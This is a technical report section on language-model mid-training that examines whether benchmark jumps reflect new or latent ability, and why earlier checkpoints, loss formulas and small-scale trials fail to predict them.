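### Gains on other tasks and harder problems

A general skill should help on tests that developers didn't use when choosing their data, but OLMo 2's gains were much smaller on those. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks until the model's release. They report only final scores on these, so the gain from mid-training is unknown. Readers can still check whether Olmo 3's lead over another model extends to the unseen tests.

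| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, used in development | 54.7 | 36.9 | +17.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics, held out | 23.7 | 24.1 | −0.4 |
| Code average, used in development | 30.7 | 21.2 | +9.5 |
| LBPP (Python problems), held out | 17.1 | 9.1 | +8.0 |

Olmo 3's lead in code carried over almost completely to the held-out tests, but its lead in mathematics disappeared. On the other two held-out tests, which cover reasoning and general knowledge, the models were within half a point of each other. The mathematics result is some evidence against a broad improvement, but it comes from a single benchmark. That benchmark, from DeepMind, consists of automatically generated school exercises and ranks models quite differently from the mathematics tests used in development. Gaperon 8B, for example, scored 34.1 on it despite averaging 16.9 on those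 tests.

Gains can also transfer from one subject to another but not back. When the IBM team trained Granite-3.3 with mathematics as the only specialised subject, its mathematics average rose from 9.0 to 36.4, but its code average rose only from 2.1 to 2.8. Adding code to the mix, with the total number of tokens unchanged, raised code to 10.7 and mathematics to 45.0. The model may have learned from the code a way of working through problems that helps in mathematics, or it may just have become better at finishing long answers.

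In another of Olmo 3's microanneals, 250 million tokens of reasoning about puzzles raised mathematics and code scores by 1 or 2 points. The puzzles had little in common with the benchmarks, so the gain is more likely to be general, but it is far smaller than the jumps from mathematical text.

Gains are often smaller on harder problems. *ReMiT* gives scores for three small models before and after 50 billion tokens of ordinary mid-training. OLMo 1B rose from 3.0 to 48.1 on GSM8K, but only from 2.9 to 10.3 on MATH. SmolLM3-3B rose from 31.6 to 64.2 on GSM8K and from 14.5 to 31.6 on MATH. The larger gain can still reflect new capability, because a model may have learned to solve four-step problems and still be unable to solve ten-step ones.

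### Models with a known training history

Nobody knows exactly what a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on generated word problems. Each problem starts as a network of quantities that depend on one another, which a template turns into a story, for example about animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. To exclude lucky guesses, a solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

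They pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, it could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. For mid-training, they continued next-token prediction on new problems with 11 to 14 operations. They compared five ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning on the same range.

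On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the versions that spent all or most of the compute on mid-training did best. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which none of the versions had been trained on, more reinforcement learning helped. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

These gains can't come from leaked questions, because the training sets don't overlap. Familiarity with the format is also an unlikely cause, since pretraining used the same kind of problem and solution throughout. A late stage can therefore extend what a model can do. The extension was modest, though, because the model could already perform every operation and learned to combine more of them, with direct practice at that length. The experiment also doesn't control for the learning rate, and a tiny model trained only on word problems may behave differently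 from one trained on the web.

In the same study, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable on problems with 2 to 10 operations, raising the score on single attempts but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining data that came from a second kind of story, using only the simplest two-operation problems. Later reinforcement learning on such stories failed when the share was 0.1% or less, but at 1% it worked for problems of up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successes, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Mid-training is less limited in this way because the text contains solutions the model could not have produced.

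### What remains after post-training

Another way to judge a jump is to give both versions of a model the same post-training and compare their scores before and after. If the gap between them disappears, post-training could easily supply what the weaker version lacked. If the gap remains, mid-training probably contributed something harder to replace. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points out that an earlier study of question-and-answer text in pretraining did not run this check, so the study left open whether its small gains would last through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

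*PRISM* shows that a base model's score can be misleading. It compares two versions of Mistral 7B, one mid-trained on mathematics and code and the other on mathematics, code and science. Before reinforcement learning, the version without science scored 47.7 on MATH500 and the other 70.7. After the same reinforcement learning, both scored 84.2, so the 23-point gap did not reflect a lasting difference in mathematical ability. One possible cause of the gap is that some mid-trained models fall into repetitive loops, which reinforcement learning penalises.

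Mid-training can also evidently add capability that a model's score does not reflect before reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on GPQA-Diamond with science data in mid-training (21.0) as without it (19.5). After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, the scores were 34.0 and 23.1. Granite-3.3 and Mistral 7B also ended well ahead on science when their mid-training included the science data.

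For the three models with full results, the average score on six benchmarks rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42 over the whole process. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning added most of the rest. When the team skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly to Granite-3.3's base model, it scored about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science than when mid-training came first.

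This comparison favors the mid-trained models. For mathematics, the team chose problems that the mid-trained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The original base models would have solved very few of these, so they would rarely have received a reward. Starting with easier problems might have let the base models catch up further.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that mid-training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning did about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. The benefit of mid-training therefore lasts into reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from this whether mid-training created an ability or made an existing one easier to reinforce, since both would have the same result.

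Gains from ordinary improvements to the data seem to persist only in part after supervised fine-tuning. Between the first and fifth candidate mixes for Olmo 3, the average base score rose by 3.4 points, and the average after fine-tuning, on a different set of tests, rose by 2.1. Between the first and third mixes, the base score rose by 1.0 point and the fine-tuned score by only 0.1.

*ReMiT* reports a clearer case of a gain that faded. One version of a model learned during mid-training to match the full output probabilities of a stronger, related model that had already been through reinforcement learning. It had a large lead right after mid-training but lost it in post-training. Another version trained on the ordinary text, with up to 20% more weight on tokens that the same stronger model predicted better. It kept its lead through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.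 A high score after mid-training therefore didn't predict which method would produce the better final model.

### The case that the ability was already there

The best argument for latent ability is that OLMo 2 needed very little mathematics text in its smallest microanneal. So little text is unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, reading and planning from scratch, and more plausibly taught it to use these skills consistently.

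Differences in individual tokens support this view. *ReMiT* compared a pretrained model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). The two made similar predictions on most tokens, and the RL model's advantage was concentrated in a few, such as "Therefore", "So", "Adding" and the marker around a final answer. Mid-training moved the pretrained model's predictions much closer to the RL model's. Giving more weight to the tokens that the RL model predicted better raised OLMo 1B's GSM8K score after mid-training from 48.1 to 61.6, with no change to the training text. If a few connecting words make so much difference, the pretrained model may already have the knowledge needed for the rest of the solution.

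Mid-training might work in much the same way as reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues cite Yue and co-authors (2025), who found that reinforcement learning helps most when a model has one attempt, and that the advantage shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With enough attempts, the model before this training could often find the same answers.

A small number of decisive tokens doesn't prove that the ability already existed. Choosing to add at the right moment is a large part of solving a word problem, even if it affects only one word. A model that can carry out each operation but can't choose between them can't yet solve the problem. The argument also needs a limit on how much training counts as drawing out an existing ability, because otherwise anything a model learns quickly would count as something it had always known.

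The parallel with reinforcement learning is also incomplete, because a model in mid-training learns from solutions it didn't write. The AIME results are hard to explain as better selection among a base model's own answers, because Mistral 7B solved no AIME 2024 problem in 64 attempts at each, but was right 29% of the time after mid-training. That training used 27 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the amount of mathematics in OLMo 2's smallest microanneal. The case for latent ability is therefore much stronger for OLMo 2, which already solved about a quarter of GSM8K and needed very little new data, than for models that learned to solve competition problems from much more data.

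## Why do earlier checkpoints fail to predict the jump?

Earlier checkpoints fail to predict the jump because developers change the learning rate and the data after saving them. The checkpoints can show how fast a model improves under the old conditions, but not how it will respond to the new ones. Benchmark scores also make forecasting harder, because a score can stay near chance while the model improves.

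### A trend line and its error

Suppose a model scored 12 on GSM8K after 1 trillion tokens, 18 after 2 trillion and 24 after 4 trillion, gaining 6 points each time its training doubled. The first two scores are invented, but the third is about what OLMo 2 7B scored at the end of pretraining. If D is the number of tokens in trillions, the line through these points is

score = 12 + 6 log₂ D.

Another 50 billion tokens bring the total to 4.05 trillion, where the trend line predicts a score of 24.1. Walsh and colleagues measured 67.5 after mid-training, about 43 points higher. On this trend, the model would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach 67.5.

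A steeper trend line would hardly improve the forecast. Even at 60 points per doubling of training tokens, 50 billion extra tokens would add only about 1 point, or 3 points if we count the tokens from all three runs the developers averaged. Any forecast based only on token count treats mid-training as a tiny extension of the run.

### What a constant learning rate leaves out

In 2024, Tissue and co-authors proposed a formula that separates the effect of lowering the learning rate from the model's other progress. As Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, present it, the loss at step t is

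L(t) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂.

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, and L₀, A, α and C are positive constants that researchers estimate from loss curves. S₂, the annealing area, is

S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · λ^(i−k),

where i runs from 1 to t, k runs from 1 to i, ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, and λ is 0.999. If the rate falls by δ at one step, S₂ grows by δ at that step, by slightly less at the next, and so on, up to a total of 1,000δ.

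At a constant learning rate, every difference in the sum is zero, so S₂ is zero too. The formula then gives the same loss curve for any value of C, so we can't estimate C from constant-rate checkpoints, however many we have. They may be enough to estimate L₀, A and α very precisely, but not to predict the effect of annealing.

By contrast, if the rate falls in a straight line from η to zero, S₂ reaches about 368η when the decay takes 1,000 steps and 900η when it takes 10,000. S₂ is proportional to η, which agrees with the finding that models trained at a higher peak rate gain more when the rate falls. However, S₁ grows more slowly while the rate is low, which offsets some of the benefit.

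Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, replace the annealing term with a more detailed one,

B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · G(ηₖ^(−γ) · Sₖ), with G(x) = 1 − (cx + 1)^(−β),

where Sₖ is the sum of the learning rates since step k. G starts at zero and levels off at 1, so each cut in the rate takes time to have its full effect. At a constant rate the whole term vanishes, which leaves four constants (B, c, β and γ) unknown.

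The team estimated the constants from the full loss curves of at most three runs: one with a constant learning rate, one with a cosine schedule, and one that cut the rate once partway through. The law then accurately predicted the loss under other schedules, including warmup-stable-decay. A few short runs with varied learning rates can therefore provide the information about rate changes that a single constant-rate run lacks, as long as the data stays the same.

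The learning rate matters even when the training data stays the same. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for only 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, and found that the checkpoints were consistently worse on general benchmarks and mathematics. The shorter runs had completed their learning-rate decay, but they had also repeated some data, so annealing may not explain the whole gap.

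Developers can't always measure the effect of annealing once and add it to every forecast, because the effect can vary between models. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which studies models trained on text and image captions, found that the benefit depended on the data mixture. For the loss on text, it also grew with model size, so a correction measured on a small model could be too low for a large one. By contrast, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that annealing lowered the final loss by a nearly constant 2.45% in models that generate text by gradually removing noise.

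The constant-rate argument applies only partly to the Allen Institute's models. Ettinger and colleagues used a cosine schedule for Olmo 3 32B, and the learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak before mid-training. Earlier checkpoints of such a run therefore contain some evidence about annealing. However, S₁ and S₂ both grow throughout the decay, so their effects are hard to separate using one run.

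LLM-jp-4, a newer generation of the Japanese models, is a clearer example. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate and made annealed copies that finished after 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each copy's scores rose rapidly once its learning rate began to fall. After about 10 trillion tokens, the developers lowered the rate again, and scores rose sharply, especially on GSM8K and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The developers had not changed the data mixture when these decays began.

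Lowering the learning rate can therefore raise GSM8K scores, although it had no measurable benefit in OLMo 2's control run. LLM-jp-4 started its decay from the full learning rate, and by then its training data included a large set of rewritten mathematical web pages and repeated copies of GSM8K's training problems. It may have already learned more mathematical skills that only showed in its scores after annealing.

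### What an unchanged mixture leaves out

A run that always used the same mixture says nothing about how another mixture would affect the model. Wang, Tissue and colleagues made this precise by training models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on web text and then switching to a more specialised dataset called Knowledge Pile. To the earlier formula they added a term for the switch,

ΔL = K · (1 − (1 + E · S)^(−δ)),

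where S is the sum of the learning rates since the switch, and K, E and δ are new constants. K is positive for the loss on the old kind of text, which rises, and negative for the loss on the new kind, which falls. Before the switch S is zero, so the term is zero too, whatever the values of the constants.

The annealing coefficient C also needed a different value after the switch, so a developer who had measured the benefit of annealing on web text would still not know its benefit on the curated mix.

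In the constant-rate experiments, the effect of the switch followed nearly the same curve from every starting checkpoint and did not change with model size. A test on an early checkpoint or a small model might therefore predict how a later switch will affect the loss. The test has to use the planned data, though, because the effect depends on the data. A collection of legal texts, which differed more from web text than Knowledge Pile did, caused a sharper change, and mixing in some of the old data made the change smaller.

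Measuring the effects of the data and the learning rate separately and then adding them can also mislead, because the best time to introduce new data depends on the learning rate schedule. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the effect of the schedule also differed between types of model. The 630-million-parameter standard model reached a lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate began to fall as soon as mathematics entered the mix than when the rate stayed constant, for all three amounts of mathematics tested. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, reached a higher loss with the falling rate in all three of its main settings, so a developer who chose its schedule based on the standard model would have chosen the wrong one.

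### From loss to benchmark score

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not give the benchmark score. To get credit for a word problem, a model usually has to produce the right final answer, and it can become much better at predicting the solution before it ever does so. Ettinger and colleagues faced this problem when they used small models to choose data, because such models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple choice. They therefore measured bits per byte,

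BPB = −log₂ p(answer) / (length of the answer in bytes),

where p(answer) is the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer.

Suppose a correct answer is 20 bytes long and its probability rises from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁰. The model's loss on that answer falls from 2 bits per byte to 1, a large improvement. But the model would still write that exact answer only about once in a million attempts, so its benchmark score would probably stay at zero. Developers can see this progress in bits per byte, but they can't predict from that alone when the score will start to rise.

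The question format hides some of the progress models make on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models trained before November 2023 on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, testing them at several points along the way. At each point, they estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed to score above chance on MMLU. They also fitted a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of compute, with R² giving the share of the variation in scores that the line explains.

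| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU rises above chance | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² operations | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts the first threshold at about 310 billion training tokens and the last at about 13 billion. Two checkpoints between these points could both score at chance on MMLU, yet one would score clearly higher after a little fine-tuning. These thresholds come from comparing different models, so they are only a rough guide to the checkpoints of a single run.

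Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU scores still rose sharply when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score. Smoother measures like this one have been proposed as a remedy. The Brier score depends on how much probability the model gives to each option, so it can register small improvements. The trend was smoother when they used cloze questions. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore can't be the only cause of the sudden rise. The results fit the idea that models first have to learn how to choose a letter.

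Near-chance scores explain little of OLMo 2 7B's jump, because the model already scored well above chance before mid-training. They explain more of the jump for the base models that solved almost no competition problems, and for the Databricks model on MMLU.

Scores can also be too erratic to extrapolate. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) reports that from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens of continued training, GSM8K scores rose from 75 to 85, while scores on another mathematics benchmark swung between 25 and 35 and finished at 27, slightly below where they began. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model, says that gains in mathematics and code came at different times during pretraining, even though the main learning rate was constant. It presents the curves as a description of one run, not as a general trend.

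### Is the jump a true discontinuity?

The evidence suggests that the jump is a steep but smooth response to a change developers make to the learning rate or data. In both loss formulas, the terms for annealing and for new data start at zero and grow gradually, so the loss curve changes slope at the switch but stays continuous. Luo, Wen and colleagues also found that when the learning rate dropped abruptly in a single step, the loss fell more smoothly over the following steps.

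The annealed copies of LLM-jp-4 are stronger evidence. Their scores began to rise at three widely separated points in the same run, each time because the developers had started to lower the learning rate. The developers could not have chosen these points if the rise had come from the model reaching a critical stage of learning. Safety tests scheduled only by training compute can therefore miss such a change, since developers can sharply raise some scores while adding only about 1% to the compute.

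New data can raise scores early in mid-training. After pretraining, the LLM-jp-4 team raised the learning rate again from zero and switched to a mix in which half of the text came from a new collection, mostly questions and instructions with answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes rapid gains on GSM8K, BBH and two other tasks while the rate was still rising. Annealing can't explain gains made during that rise, so the new data probably caused them. The rise took 2,000 steps, or about 17 billion tokens. This was little more than 1% of the mid-training stage, but the weights still changed through many small updates.

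MMLU improved later in the stage, while GSM8K fell again after its early rise and recovered only in post-training. The developers suggest that the model had temporarily specialised in the mid-training data without losing its mathematical ability. The same may have happened in the earlier LLM-jp experiments, where a model lost nearly all of its GSM8K gain after too much mid-training at a fixed rate.

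*PRISM* reports scores for a 3-billion-parameter model with several amounts of mid-training. The model's average mathematics score rose from 26.3 to 40.2 with 10.5 billion tokens, then to 42.1 with 15.7 billion and 42.4 with 31.5 billion. The shrinking gains are consistent with a smooth curve that levels off, but 86% of the rise had already happened by 10.5 billion tokens, the smallest amount tested.

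OLMo 2's smallest microanneal produced a 35-point gain with only 576 million tokens. If the batches held about 4 million tokens, as they did for Olmo 3 7B, this took roughly 140 steps. A score could still jump within a few of those steps, especially on questions that depend on one fact or method with its own learning threshold.

OLMo 2's checkpoints from within mid-training are public. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses them to study how bias develops in the 1B, 7B and 13B models. Researchers could run GSM8K on the same checkpoints to see how the score rises during mid-training, without training any new models.

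### Annealing a copy of the model

The most direct way to predict the jump is to copy a checkpoint, apply the planned changes and test the result. Annealing each copy of LLM-jp-4 took about 0.21 trillion tokens, or 3% of the first pretraining phase. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, estimates that four such tests could take 4 trillion tokens, or about 16% of the compute for the whole 25-trillion-token run.

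Annealing a copy on the old data predicts only part of the jump. In OLMo 2, this control run scored only 1.7 points below the fullest trial mix on the multiple-choice suite, but 19.5 points below it on the sample of GSM8K questions.

The copy therefore has to be trained on the new data too. For OLMo 2, that trial is almost as long as a real mid-training run, so the developers learn what will happen only shortly before it does. They can get an earlier forecast from an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model, but they then have to assume that the effect will carry over.

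Comparing many data mixes can use more tokens than mid-training itself. The LLM-jp-4 team tested 16 mixes with about 100 billion tokens each, for a total of 1.6 trillion, compared with 1.26 trillion for the final mid-training. Forecasts from such tests can also fail after post-training. In the team's tests, one set of science and mathematics questions had a large positive effect on a suite of Japanese and English benchmarks, 1.9 on a scale that compares the effect with the unexplained variation. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect was close to zero, at −0.15.

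### Averaging checkpoints instead

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate can imitate annealing without any extra training. Suppose a developer averages four checkpoints saved at equal intervals. Three of the four contain the updates made between the first and second checkpoints, so the average includes three-quarters of those updates. It includes half of the updates between the second and third checkpoints, and a quarter of those between the third and fourth. The result resembles a run in which the learning rate fell to three-quarters, then a half, then a quarter of its original value.

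*WSM* (2025) uses this idea to choose how much weight to give each checkpoint in order to imitate a particular learning-rate decay. The imitation is approximate because a model trained at a lower rate would have followed a different path and received different updates.

Averaging checkpoints can approximate annealing well. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares two copies of a model, one trained at a constant learning rate and the other annealed, for 250 billion tokens each. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored clearly higher than both copies. The paper concludes that averaging can match an annealed model at any point in training.

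NVIDIA used checkpoint averaging to track the progress of Nemotron 3 Super. At each point, it tried three averages, covering the last 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint on average across 12 benchmarks. Picking the best of three by score probably exaggerates the gain a little. The advantage nearly disappeared as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens, as one would expect if averaging and annealing remove the same noise.

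Averaging checkpoints was less useful for approximating long learning-rate decays. In NVIDIA's tests on a smaller model, averaging beat real annealing when approximating a decay of about 500 billion tokens, but not 1 or 1.5 trillion. Droste and colleagues also averaged checkpoints from the end of Soofi S's annealing stage, when the learning rate was already low, and found evidence of only small gains in German.

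Because averaging adds no new data, it can't predict what a curated mix will teach the model.

### Trying the new data on a smaller scale

Microanneals can predict which sources of data will help. A standard microanneal for Olmo 3 used 10 billion tokens, so the 80 runs for mathematics would have used up to 800 billion, eight times as many as one final mid-training run. The main weakness of microanneals is that they test sources separately. In OLMo 2's trials, adding both mathematics and instruction data raised the score on the GSM8K sample less than adding mathematics alone.

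Ettinger and colleagues therefore followed the microanneals with integration tests, in which they trained on complete candidate mixes of 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned the resulting models. These tests measure the jump directly, but only for the model tested. The team developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model, so the forecast for the larger model still depended on the gains carrying over.

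Published scores allow a rough check of how well gains from the late training stages carry over from a smaller model to a larger one. The simplest forecast is that both models will gain the same number of points. For Olmo 3, this would have been 15 points too high on the mathematics average. A better forecast is that the late stages will eliminate the same share of errors in the larger model as in the smaller one.

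| Family | Larger model before the late stages | Forecast from the smaller model | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | 33.2 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7B to 32B | 48.4 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Marin, 8B to 32B | 25.8 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Apertus, 8B to 70B | 34.2 | 42.4 | 40.6 |

The rule's forecasts are never more than about 3 points off, even though the two sizes didn't always train on the same number of tokens. They are always slightly too high, which fits the modest decline in gains as models get larger. The rule does much worse on MATH alone, where it forecast 27.2 for Marin 32B and the actual score was 36.8. It may be useful for an average over several tests, but it is unreliable for a single difficult one.

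Small differences between mixes are also hard to measure. NVIDIA continued training a smaller Nemotron model for 100 billion tokens, including 1 billion tokens of generated multiple-choice questions. MMLU rose from 77.22 to 77.51, and AIME 2024 rose from 53.3 to 56.7. The AIME gain is equivalent to solving one more of the competition's 30 problems.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, found a much cheaper way to compare mixtures. They train a separate copy of the model on each kind of data, such as mathematics or code, and then combine the weights:

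θ(α) = θ₀ + Σ αₖ (θₖ − θ₀).

θ₀ is the starting model, θₖ is the copy trained on data of kind k, and αₖ is that data's proposed share of the mixture. As long as the copies stay close to the starting model, their combination roughly matches a model trained on the mixed data. The approximation leaves out part of the interaction between the sources, or how learning from one kind of text changes what the model learns from another.

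Training four copies on 5 billion tokens each takes 20 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for ten trial runs of 200 billion. The method ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as actually training on them did, with a rank correlation above 0.9. But in a test with mathematics and code, the combined models' scores were consistently offset from those of models trained on the mixtures. The method can therefore help a developer choose a mixture, but it doesn't predict how large the jump will be.

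### Fine-tuning before testing

Fine-tuning each checkpoint on the same task data reveals progress that a direct test can miss. It also takes little compute, since the datasets Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used had at most 200 million tokens. Alongside its direct tests, the ZGCM-1 team also briefly fine-tuned a series of checkpoints to see what each could then do.

This method predicts only the score after fine-tuning, so a developer who wants to predict the base model's jump still needs to run a trial with the new data.

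Wang and Heckel found that the result also depends on the fine-tuning data, so a developer should use the same dataset at every checkpoint. Even then, the R² of 0.95 measures only how well a line fits models that researchers have already tested, not how accurately it would predict a model trained on a new kind of data.
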